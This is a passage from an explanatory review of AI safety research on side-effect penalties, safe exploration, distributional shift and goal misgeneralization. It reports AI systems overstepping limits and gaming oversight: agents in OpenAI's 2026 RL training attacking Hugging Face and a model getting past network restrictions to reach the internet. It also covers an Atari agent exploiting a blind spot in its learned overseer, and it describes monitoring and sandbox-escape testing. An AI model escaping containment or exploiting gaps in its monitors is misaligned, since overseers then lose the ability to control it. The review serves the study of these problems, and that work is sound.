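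Wainwright and Eckersley then added a penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. On static levels where the agent had to build patterns, a penalty weight of 1 reduced damage to green cells from 0.35 to 0.21 of the possible maximum, but also reduced task performance from 0.48 to 0.42. A weight of 2 reduced damage to 0.13 and performance to 0.27.

The penalty did much worse where the world changed by itself. Some levels contain "spawners", which keep producing yellow cells at random. On levels where the agent had to remove patterns near a spawner, a penalty weight of just 0.5 raised the disturbance of yellow cells from 0.09 to 0.91. As expected from the sushi example, the agent was destroying new growth to return the grid to its starting state. On levels where the agent only had to find the exit, a weight of 0.1 cut its success rate from 64% to 6.7% without protecting the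 green cells.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tried AUP on the same game, SafeLife, which has billions of states, far too many for the random goals used in the gridworlds. The researchers instead let an agent wander at random for 100,000 steps and trained a small network to compress what it saw into a single number with no intended meaning. Increasing that number became the only auxiliary goal. The agent spent another million steps learning to do this, and only then trained on its real task with the AUP penalty.

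| Task | Side effects, as a share of those of PPO without a penalty | Reward compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 27.8% | Higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns near spawners | 39% | 111% |

The most impressive result is in the last row, where the grid contained spawners. The simple penalty on changed cells usually left the agent with no reward at all, whereas AUP prevented most of the damage and slightly improved performance. This result is a counterexample to Wainwright and Eckersley's speculation that safer behaviour must reduce performance.

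The results in the other rows are more mixed. On the tasks in the second and third rows, the simple penalty prevented more damage than AUP did, though it earned less reward. Turner's group adjusted the settings only on the task in the first row, where AUP reduced side effects the most. The group also tested the agents on the same levels used for training, usually sets of eight. In a separate experiment, side effects tended to increase with the number of training levels, although AUP still caused fewer than PPO in every setting.

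Turner and colleagues couldn't fully explain their success. They suspected that one goal was enough because destroying patterns makes most goals harder to achieve. Yet four or eight goals gave worse results than one. When they increased the penalty too far, the agent stopped moving.

### Future tasks, and the baseline again

In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) described earlier penalties as "somewhat ad-hoc" and tried to give a more principled reason for penalizing side effects. They argued that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place, such as put flowers in a vase, which it can't do if it has broken the vase.

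The agent therefore receives an extra reward for being able to complete an unknown future task, which is to reach a state chosen at random, with all states equally likely. The reward is the average of γ^N over all states, where N is the number of steps needed to reach a state and γ is slightly less than 1. A state that takes fewer steps to reach adds more to the average, and an unreachable state adds nothing.

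By itself, this reward leads to interference. A person who eats their lunch makes every future task involving that lunch impossible, so the agent has a reason to take the lunch away. The remedy was to compare the agent with an imaginary one that has done nothing so far and then attempts the same future task. If the real agent would need n steps and the inactive one n′, the task contributes γ^max(n, n′) to the reward. The real agent loses reward if it has made the task harder but gains nothing by making it easier than it would have been anyway, so it gets no reward for saving a lunch that the person would otherwise have eaten.

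Krakovna and colleagues proved that this removes the incentive to interfere in worlds without chance events. In those worlds it also gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability, so the main gain was a better justification for an existing penalty. In gridworlds, the new method avoided both side effects and interference. The proof assumes an inactive policy has already been chosen, and they left how to choose one to later work.

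They also rejected the stepwise baseline, using the example of an agent that leaves a house to go to the store. If it doesn't close the door behind it, the wind will knock over a vase. The stepwise baseline penalizes the agent for the vase when it opens the door. After that, the broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent has no further reason to close the door. Comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had never left the house does give it a reason to close the door.

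But the same comparison had led an agent to put a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt. Closing the door and returning the vase both cancel an effect of the agent's earlier action. People want the agent to close the door but not to return the vase, because opening the door was only a means of getting out, while saving the vase was the goal. A penalty that depends only on states of the world cannot distinguish the two cases. I think this is the most serious known failure, because the missing information is about what the designer wanted, and the penalty was meant to work without it.

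### What became of impact penalties

The people who developed these methods had doubts early on. In talk slides posted by the Future of Life Institute (2019), Krakovna asked how well "(if at all)" any of these approaches could work for a generally intelligent machine in the real world. She also asked whether measuring side effects was useful, or whether an agent could simply learn to avoid them with people guiding its training. She was still discussing the difficulty of defining side effects in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). Turner's group was more hopeful in 2020 and expected AUP to "scale to useful applications", though it warned developers not to rely blindly on even a well-tested penalty.

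The emphasis also moved towards agents that gain too much control. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) includes the original work on AUP, but its title doesn't mention side effects. This was a natural move because AUP had penalized gains in ability from the beginning.

The formula has since reappeared in work on language models. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, name three weaknesses of AUP: the agent must work out how well it could do on every auxiliary goal, there is no principled way to choose λ, and there is no guarantee about how often harm occurs. They replace the auxiliary goals with overseers, which can be smaller models or simple checks. Each overseer scores both each action the agent proposes and a safe fallback, such as deferring to a person. The penalty is the total difference between the two sets of scores.

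Their method adjusts the weight as the agent works:

new λ = λ + η × (loss − α),

where the loss is 1 after a harmful action and 0 after a harmless one, α is the rate of harm the user will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustment. If α is 5%, one harmful action raises the weight by as much as 19 harmless ones lower it. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of harm will settle at or below the target, provided that the agent becomes safe once the weight is high enough. In tests on software tasks and on games that offer chances to act unethically, the measured rates came close to the targets.

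This approach handles the choice of weight better than anything from 2018–2020. It still needs a safe fallback, which is easier to find for an agent that can stop and ask than for a car on a winding road. Even so, an agent that stops halfway through reorganising a company's files may leave them unusable. The guarantee also applies to an average, and the weight rises only after the harm has happened. That is acceptable for small, frequent errors, but not for an action that destroys the only copy of something.

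General penalties for side effects may matter less now that agents often start from pretrained models, which developers first train on a very large body of general data and then adapt to particular tasks. No designer could list everything an agent should leave alone, but a pretrained model can supply much of that list. In 2018 Krakovna's group thought it unclear whether an agent could learn a general rule against side effects from human oversight, and doubted that oversight would be as reliable as a built-in penalty. They expected the answer to depend on how varied the agent's training was, and pretraining provides far more variety than they could have assumed.

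A language model that knows a vase is fragile could still break it if its training rewarded only the finished task. Overman and Bayati's software experiment illustrates this gap between knowing about harm and having a reason to avoid it, since weaker overseers had to restrain a more capable agent. However, that agent was adversarially misaligned by design, so the experiment is evidence about whether oversight can restrain a capable system with bad aims. It doesn't measure how often an ordinary agent damages things it knows it should leave alone.

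## Did research on safe exploration make training by trial and error safe?

Research on safe exploration reduced the number of harmful mistakes that agents make while learning, but nobody showed that an agent could learn a complicated task by trial and error without making any. For several years this mattered less than researchers had expected, because developers could train most agents in settings where mistakes did little harm. The problem became urgent in 2026, when OpenAI twice paused the training of advanced models that could run code and use other tools.

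Amodei and colleagues thought safe exploration was probably the most studied of their five problems. An agent explores by trying actions that don't look best, often the ones whose consequences it understands least. The worst result in an Atari game is a lost life, but an agent flying a real helicopter can crash it.

A hard-coded rule, like the one that makes a helicopter climb when it nears the ground, covers only the hazards its designer has listed. A rule against putting a wet mop in a socket doesn't stop the cleaning robot from mopping around an extension lead, and the designer may not think of that hazard until it causes an accident.

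### One mistake in ten thousand

Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of taking a catastrophic action at each step, and training lasts a million steps. The expected number of catastrophes is

1,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 100.

The final policy, the rule by which the trained agent chooses its actions, may be perfectly safe, but the hundred catastrophes will already have happened during training. For a 95% chance of training without a catastrophe, the catastrophe rate would have to be about 1 in 20 million. This assumes a constant rate, which is a simplification because most agents make more mistakes early in training, but testing the finished agent doesn't detect those early mistakes.

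"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) described several ways to reduce the number of dangerous mistakes an agent makes while learning. The agent could practise in simulation or start from demonstrations by an expert. It could aim to avoid very bad outcomes instead of maximizing the average, or ask a person before doing anything risky. It could also explore freely where every mistake is recoverable, as a quadcopter can when it is high enough for someone to rescue it before it crashes.

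### Reward with a limit on harm

The approach that OpenAI's researchers later proposed as a standard was constrained RL. The designer gives the agent a cost function as well as a reward function, and sets a limit d on the cost:

maximize J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d.

Here π is the policy, J_r is its expected total reward and J_c is its expected total cost. In the example of the box and the vase, the straight path breaks the vase and scores 6, and the detour scores 4. Suppose a broken vase has a cost of 1 and the limit d is 0.05. The best permitted policy then takes the straight path in 5% of runs, for an average score of 4.1. The designer has to decide only how often the robot may break a vase, not how many points a vase is worth. But the robot still maximizes reward, so it breaks the vase as often as the limit allows.

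A common way to solve such a problem is the Lagrangian form, which turns the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ:

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J_r(π) − λ × (J_c(π) − d).

In practice, the program raises λ while the cost is above the limit and lowers λ while the cost is below it. Overman and Bayati's rule for adjusting the weight on their overseers' penalty, described in the previous section, works the same way.

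The vase example also shows why this method doesn't make exploration safe, since the robot learns to avoid breaking vases only by breaking them. Suppose λ starts at 0 and changes after each run by 0.1 × (cost − 0.05). The robot prefers the detour only once λ is above 2, and each broken vase raises λ by 0.095, so it breaks 22 vases before it first takes the detour. If training continues long enough, the average settles at one broken vase per twenty runs, as the designer specified.

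Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, tried to keep every intermediate policy close to the limit. Their algorithm, CPO, uses data from the current policy to estimate how a slightly different one would change the reward and the cost. It then picks the policy with the highest estimated reward among those that stay within the cost limit and differ little from the current one. Small changes matter because the estimates become unreliable for a policy that behaves very differently. Achiam and his co-authors proved that the expected cost after an update is at most

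d + √(2δ) × γ × ε / (1 − γ)².

Here δ is the size of the permitted change, γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later costs less weight, and ε is the most that expected cost can shift, in any state, when the new policy chooses a single action. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the formula comes to about d + 1,400ε, where d is the limit. Even if ε is only 0.01, the cost could exceed the limit by 14. For comparison, an agent that incurs the maximum cost of 1 at every step has a total discounted cost of 100. The guarantee is therefore loose, and because it applies to an average, a policy can satisfy it and still cause a rare disaster. In simulated tests of robots learning to move, CPO did enforce the limits.

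### Safety Gym

CPO did much worse two years later, in a test that Achiam himself helped to design. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated worlds that OpenAI released in 2019. A robot has to reach a goal, press a button or push a box while avoiding dangerous areas, fragile vases and moving objects called gremlins. The layout changes in every episode so that the robot can't memorise a safe route.

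The researchers compared two ordinary RL algorithms, PPO and the older, related TRPO, with Lagrangian versions of both and with CPO. They averaged each algorithm's results over 18 environments and reported them as a fraction of PPO's.

| Method | Reward | Excess over the cost limit after training | Rate of unsafe steps over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
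| PPO, Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO, Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The Lagrangian methods nearly met the limit but lost most of the reward. With the simplest robot, TRPO's Lagrangian version kept 57% of PPO's reward. With a four-legged robot that also had to learn to walk, it kept 5%, and PPO's Lagrangian version kept none. CPO earned more but broke the limit in almost every world, which Ray and colleagues attributed to errors in its approximations. They had tuned each method by hand and cautioned that the results might not show the best each method could do.

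The limit allowed 25 unsafe steps in an episode of 1,000, so an agent that met it exactly throughout 10 million training steps would still take 250,000 unsafe ones. That may be acceptable if an unsafe step means brushing against a vase, but no company could accept it if it means injuring someone. Ray's group also identified a basic limitation of standard algorithms that learn only from fresh experience: "they must continually experience unsafe events in order to learn about them."

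Critics of constrained RL also argued that a designer who can write down the wrong reward can write down the wrong cost, so the constraint may only move the problem from the reward to the cost. Ray and colleagues replied that a program could learn costs from human data, just as it can learn rewards, and that costs should carry over better from one job to the next. For example, a rule against hitting people applies whatever the robot is building. This is a reasonable argument for keeping rewards and costs separate, but it was a conjecture that their experiments didn't test.

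### A person with a veto

An agent can learn without experiencing a disaster if somebody stops it in time. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues had a person watch every frame as an RL agent played three Atari games. The person replaced any catastrophic action with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty for having tried it. After about four and a half hours, the researchers trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions and take over from them. They set it to be overcautious, since blocking a safe action does little harm.

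These games contain no real catastrophes, so the researchers chose actions to count as catastrophes. In Pong, the agent must not move its paddle close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders it must not shoot its own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner it must not lose a life on the first level. Agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game without oversight, but with it they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker also stopped an agent that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

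In a comparison run, the agent received the penalty but nobody blocked its actions, and it never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could gain, so breaking the rule was never worthwhile. But the agent kept forgetting the rule, because once it avoided the forbidden zone it got no more practice at avoiding it, and further training overwrote what it had learned. Even after an agent had mastered Pong, its probability of making a forbidden move varied between one in a billion and three in ten. When the researchers stopped the training and removed the randomness from its choices, it stopped attempting forbidden moves. This is strong evidence, at least for that algorithm, that a good objective isn't enough to keep a learner safe while it is learning.

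The method failed in Road Runner. An agent can earn more points there by dying at the right moment, because it then repeats part of the easy first level. The Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found a part of the screen where the Blocker failed to detect the danger, and deaths rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mislabelled frames and retrained the Blocker, which cut the rate from 0.002 deaths per frame to 0.0001, the same one in ten thousand as in the earlier example. An agent with no oversight died fifty times as often, at a rate of 0.005.

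Saunders and colleagues also worked out how much human time the method needs:

time = seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed.

For Pong this was 0.8 seconds × 166 observations × 120 examples, or a little over four hours. Examples were plentiful because the untrained agent kept trying to enter the forbidden zone. If the agent had already learned elsewhere to avoid the zone, it would have tried only about once in 100,000 observations, and collecting 120 examples would have taken 110 days. The estimate for Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges, was at least a year. A safer agent makes its overseer harder to train, which is a problem because safer agents are the ones people would most want to release into the real world.

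### Why the demand fell

Ray and colleagues expected RL to move out of simulators and into the real world, because people and complex systems are hard to simulate. That mostly didn't happen for the most prominent systems of the following years. Language models learn from existing text before they take any actions, so the main part of their training involves no exploration. This resembles the 2016 suggestion of starting from demonstrations, on a much larger scale. A pretrained model can learn from text that putting a wet mop in an electrical socket is dangerous, without having to try it. Developers could also train on recorded human judgements instead of letting the model experiment on its users.

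Developers can also let an agent make mistakes in software, where they are easy to undo. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how this works for ROME, a tool-using language model from Alibaba. Each programming task comes with instructions, tests of the finished work and a software environment that a computer can rebuild exactly. The agent edits files, runs commands, sees what happened and tries again, all inside a sandbox isolated from other systems. If it deletes everything, the developers start a new copy. The software through which the agent works can also intercept destructive commands, much as a built-in rule can make a helicopter climb when it flies too low.

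Work on constrained RL continued in robotics and in simulations for robotics, because restarting a robot arm doesn't undo an injury it has caused. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (Zhang, Vuong and Ross, 2020) introduced a simpler algorithm that did better on simulated robots, again with only an approximate bound on the worst constraint violation. Other researchers extended Safety Gym into a larger benchmark, *GUARD* (2023).

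Human intervention also became a working method for training physical robots. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes systems in which an operator takes over when a robot's exploration becomes unsafe or unproductive, and the robot learns from the correction. In most of them, the operator still has to watch, decide when to step in and supply the right action. *UniIntervene++* gives those jobs to a second learning agent but keeps a person as a backstop. Nine years after *Trial without Error*, researchers were still trying to reduce the human overseer's workload.

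### Language models with tools

A sandbox makes exploration safe only if the agent stays inside it. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, after its agents attacked the platform Hugging Face in July. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the monitoring the company then applied to all RL training in which its more capable models used tools. Automated classifiers check each small piece of text the model produces and pass concerns to automated investigators. The company aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If a critical security boundary has probably been breached, staff should pause the activity unless they can rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes. OpenAI estimated that the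 monitoring adds 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

On 20 September an OpenAI research model in training got past its network restrictions and gained limited access to the internet. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report drawing on TechCrunch, adds that an agent reached a public chatbot service during a training task. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The company later said that the pause had hurt its competitive position and that it didn't know whether other laboratories followed comparable standards.

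On 28 September OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and trace the practice to safety-critical industries. OpenAI's proposal applies this kind of argument to training instead of deployment, although *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already covered both. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody has seen before.

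OpenAI's guidelines cover only the reinforcement learning stage. According to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express, developers should avoid rewarding bad behaviour, strengthen the sandboxes and monitor the agents live. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reports that someone from another team writes a dissenting report on each case and that every senior reviewer can veto the run. If nobody answers a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. These are useful checks on a team that wants its run to go ahead, but the people with a veto are the company's own senior managers, who also lose out when a run is delayed.

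In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company announced that by 18 November it had introduced safety cases and concluded that responsible frontier training should have no live internet access.

### How closely this matches the 2016 problem

The September incident fits the 2016 description in its timing and setting. The agent was still learning, and its designers were relying on what Amodei and colleagues called bounded exploration, which works only if the boundary holds. The incident also fits because a training run with enough actions will include some very unlikely ones, so a model that almost never leaves its sandbox may still do so during training.

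OpenAI's monitoring resembles the Blocker, but the Blocker vetoed actions before they reached the game, while OpenAI's alerts may come half an hour after an action. IT之家 reports that OpenAI can now cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of a stop command, but a person or program must first give that command. This is fast enough to interrupt a long intrusion, but not to prevent a single irreversible act.

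The cause looks different from that in the 2016 examples, where an agent does harm because it doesn't know what will happen, like the robot with the wet mop. Ignorance doesn't seem to explain getting past a network restriction, which usually takes some skill. Training a language model by RL does involve exploration in the technical sense, since the model makes varied attempts and training reinforces the ones that score well. But the closest precedent in the older research is the Road Runner agent, which learned to exploit the gap in its overseer because doing so raised its score.

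Constrained RL doesn't help much here either. The program must be able to measure harm, and the designer must set an acceptable rate of it, but a developer who could reliably detect every unauthorised action would already have solved much of the problem. OpenAI has instead used teams of its strongest models to search for ways out of its sandboxes. Saunders and colleagues recommended a similar approach in 2017, in which an agent seeks out catastrophes to give the overseer enough examples to learn from. Unlike the cleaning robot, which becomes safer as it learns about electricity, a model becomes harder to contain as it learns more about networks, so OpenAI will have to repeat the search with every stronger model.

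## Did models become reliable in situations unlike their training data?

Models became better at working in unfamiliar situations, largely because developers trained them on such varied data that fewer situations were unfamiliar. They improved less, and less evenly, at detecting when they were likely to fail. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues had asked for models that would perform well on new data most of the time, and would detect when they were performing badly so that they could act cautiously or ask a person.

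A model can perform well on unfamiliar inputs without being able to recognise when it is likely to be wrong, or the reverse. *Concrete Problems* reports first-hand observations of speech recognisers that were trained on clean recordings and failed on noisy ones, while remaining highly confident in their wrong transcriptions. A recogniser that marked those transcriptions as doubtful would be no more accurate, but a doctor dictating notes would know which lines to check.

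### Reweighting the training data

Write x for an input, such as a sound recording, and y for the correct output, such as its transcription. Let p₀ be the distribution of the training data and p* the distribution the model meets in use. One approach that Amodei and colleagues described assumes covariate shift, which means that some inputs become more or less common but the correct output for each input stays the same:

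p₀(y | x) = p*(y | x).

The developer can then weight each training example by p*(x)/p₀(x), so that each kind of input counts in proportion to how often it occurs in use. The developer can use the weighted examples to estimate the model's error rate in the new setting or to retrain the model.

Suppose noisy speech makes up 1% of the training data and 50% of use. Each noisy clip gets a weight of 0.5/0.01 = 50, and each clean clip gets 0.5/0.99, or about 0.505. In a thousand clips, the ten noisy ones have a total weight of 500, as much as the other 990 together. If the recogniser mishears 5% of the clean clips and three of the ten noisy ones, its unweighted error rate is about 5%, but the weighted estimate is 17.5%.

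The weighted figure better predicts what users will experience, but ten clips account for half the total weight. One more mistake on a noisy clip would raise the figure by five percentage points. The thousand clips are equivalent to only about 40 equally weighted ones by the usual formula for effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw². If the training data contained no noisy speech, the weight for noisy clips would be infinite and the method would fail.

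The developer can use untranscribed recordings to estimate how common noisy speech is in use, but not to test the assumption of covariate shift, which is that a given sound is as likely to mean a given word in use as it was in training. In some American accents "pen" sounds like "pin", so the same sound may need a different transcription when the recogniser moves to another region. To detect this, somebody has to label the new recordings with the words the speakers meant. Amodei and colleagues considered the assumption a particular problem for safety, because a system that relies on it may fail silently when it is false.

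"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also suggested training a model on several distributions at once so that it might cope with a new one. One of its authors had seen this work in speech recognition. Later developments supported this suggestion more than the paper's more mathematical ones.

### Special methods and ordinary accuracy

Researchers developed many training methods meant to make models robust to distributional shift. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) compared three of them with standard training, which minimizes the average error. They used ten datasets with shifts that arise in practice, such as tumour images from a new hospital.

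All three methods use labels identifying the hospital, camera or other "domain" each example comes from. CORAL trains the network to produce features with similar averages and correlations in every domain. IRM penalizes features for which the best final classifier differs between domains. Group DRO concentrates training on the domain where the model currently does worst.

| Task | Standard training, familiar conditions | Standard training, after the shift | CORAL, after the shift | IRM, after the shift | Group DRO, after the shift |
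|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours, new hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| Animal species, new cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Land use, later years, worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| Code completion, new projects | 75.4 | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |
| Toxic comments, worst demographic group | 92.2 | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |

The figures are percentages of correct answers, except those for animal species, which are F1 scores. An F1 score accounts for both missed animals and false identifications. For toxic comments, "familiar conditions" means the overall average.

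The special methods clearly helped only with toxic comments, and even there Group DRO remained 22 points below the average. They probably helped there partly because every demographic group already appeared in the training data, so the method could give more weight to the neglected ones. With hospitals, the training data can't show how a new hospital will differ from those already included.

A drop in accuracy can also have other causes. In another of the datasets, models have to find heads of wheat in photographs, which is harder in densely planted fields whether or not a model has seen such fields before. Where they could, Koh and colleagues therefore trained a second model on a mixture of old and new data and tested it on the new data. The land-use figure of 48.6 comes from such a model, so unfamiliarity seems to explain the drop to 32.3. However, they chose datasets with large drops and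 left out others where realistic shifts did little harm, including one on recognising objects seen from cars in different places. Their results therefore show that shifts can be serious, but can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found a surprisingly regular pattern across more than 3,000 models. They rescaled accuracies with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and on many datasets the results fell close to a straight line:

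Φ⁻¹(accuracy on new data) ≈ a + b × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on familiar data).

One study tested 219 models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, on new photographs that other researchers had collected in much the same way. The line relating the models' accuracy on ImageNet to their accuracy on the new photographs accounted for 99.6% of the variation. On another dataset, training for longer, adding more data of the same kind or changing the model's size moved a model along the line but not off it. Improvements in accuracy therefore carried over to new data, but a gap remained that developers couldn't close with these changes alone.

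The tumour images were an exception. Models that were 95% accurate on slides from familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% to 95% on slides from a new hospital, which stained and imaged its slides differently. Since a slide either contains tumour tissue or doesn't, 50% is no better than guessing. Someone choosing between these models by their accuracy on slides from familiar hospitals couldn't have told which ones would work at the new one.

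### What pretraining changed

CLIP, an image model that OpenAI released in 2021, did much better under some shifts. It learned from a very large and varied collection of pictures paired with text, and could then classify a picture by matching it to a written description. This is called zero-shot use because the model doesn't train on the benchmark's own labelled examples. According to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), zero-shot CLIP shrank the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on natural variations of it by up to 75%. None of the three special methods came close to this in the WILDS tests, but those tests used different datasets, so the comparison is loose.

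The variety of the training data seems to matter more for robustness than the amount. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) ruled out the size of the training set as the cause of CLIP's robustness, because more data from the same distribution makes a model more accurate but no more robust than that accuracy would predict. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) compared versions with different training data and found that those trained on large web collections were robust, while those trained on captioned ImageNet pictures were not.

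The advantage is also easy to lose. It almost disappeared when CLIP's developers trained a classifier on the full set of ImageNet labels. *Quality Not Quantity* (2022) notes more generally that training on a target distribution can improve accuracy there while making the model less robust elsewhere. A company that adapts a pretrained model closely to its own customers may therefore lose some of the robustness gained from pretraining.

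Researchers disagree about whether CLIP can handle new kinds of images or had already seen those kinds in training. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) retrained CLIP models without the training images most similar to the test images, and they did about as well as before. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) looked at whole domains, such as sketches, and concluded that CLIP's apparent robustness often came from having those domains in its training data.

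These findings are compatible, because removing the closest matches to a test sketch still leaves many other sketches. The overlapping-domains explanation also fits a result in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024), where CLIP was no more robust than standard ImageNet models to artificially corrupted images. Miller's group had also found that pretraining changed the relationship between accuracy on old and new data for wildlife photographs but not for satellite images, and that it didn't make accuracy at the new hospital more predictable.

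A model trained on sketches is fine for someone who wants to classify sketches. Relying on training examples is a bigger problem for rare emergencies, which may be missing even from a very large dataset.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

If a model can't perform well everywhere, it should at least notice when an input is unfamiliar. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed a very simple test a few months after *Concrete Problems*. A classifier usually converts its raw score z for each class into a probability with the softmax function:

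p(class k | x) = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j).

Hendrycks and Gimpel took the largest of these probabilities as the model's confidence and treated inputs with low confidence as suspect.

This confidence is misleading if taken literally. A classifier of handwritten digits was on average 91% confident when given random noise. But it was usually even more confident about real digits, so its confidence still helped distinguish digits from noise. The researchers measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a random familiar input gets a higher confidence score than a random unfamiliar one. Guessing gives 50%. The digit classifier had an AUROC of 90% for digits against noise, and a classifier of small photographs of objects had an AUROC of 95% for those photographs against photographs of scenes.

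The test was much weaker when the unfamiliar data resembled the familiar data. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a program to label parts of speech in the *Wall Street Journal*. The test's AUROC was 80% for tweets but only 61% for weblogs, which are closer in style to newspaper articles. The program's average confidence on the weblogs was 93%.

Five years later, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described this baseline as "nontrivial to surpass". Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) criticised the whole approach in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, because a model being uncertain about an input is not the same as the input being unfamiliar. A classifier of cats and dogs may be uncertain about a blurred photograph of a cat, and certain that a fox is a dog. They found that larger models and more data did not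 solve the problem.

Their criticism matters less if the purpose is to catch mistakes, since a person should probably check the blurred cat too. The fox is still a problem, because the classifier gets it wrong and its confidence doesn't indicate the error.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong thing

Most of this research assumed that a model would become less competent in an unfamiliar situation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated that an agent can instead stay competent but pursue something other than what its training was meant to teach. This failure is called goal misgeneralization.

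Their main experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts on the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin earns 10 points and nothing else earns any. The researchers trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, always with the coin at the far right. They then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

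The reward in this experiment was correct, but "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward on every training level. Nothing in training favoured the intended goal, and going right was apparently easier to learn. The coin had always been at the end wall, so the agent might instead have learned to go to the wall. To test this, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent went through it and kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall.

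Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and tested an agent on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of them. A simple program that ignored the coin and moved right, sometimes jumping, collected it in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues thought the small difference might only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive.

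Their own method, ACE, let the agent explore new levels without reward and work out two possible goals. A person then chose the right one, and the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of levels. This suggests that a little human feedback can be very useful if the person is asked the right question. But ACE is the company's proprietary algorithm, which makes the result hard for others to check, and the test covered only this game.

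More varied training also helped. Goal misgeneralization became much rarer in Langosco's experiment when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. Shah, Varma and colleagues found in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough. In a maze where the agent had to find a piece of cheese, however, Langosco's group had to vary the cheese's position over quite a large area before the agent stopped relying on location. The original 100,000 CoinRun levels varied in almost every respect except the coin's position, and a designer can only add the right kind of variety after noticing which two goals the training data fail to separate.

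The CoinRun failure is a fault in learning under the 2016 classification, because the objective was right, but the agent's behaviour looks more like the result of a wrong objective. Langosco and colleagues argued that such failures could be more dangerous than incompetence, much as MIRI had argued about wrong goals.

It also makes unfamiliar situations harder to detect from the agent's own estimates. The CoinRun agent has a part called the critic, which predicts how much reward is still to come. Its predictions were highest near the end of the level whether or not a coin was there, so an overseer who relied on them would have thought the agent was about to succeed.

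CoinRun is weaker evidence about agents' goals. A habit of moving right takes no planning, and the agent's critic assigned high value to the wall, yet the agent moved past it, which doesn't look like a single coherent goal. Langosco and colleagues say that goal misgeneralization can occur without the agent actively optimizing a learned inner objective. To distinguish goal-directed behavior from incompetence, they compared how likely an agent's path would be if it were pursuing a goal with how likely it would be if it were following a fixed rule. In a gridworld, this method correctly classified an agent heading for the goal's old position as goal-directed and a lost agent as not. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds.

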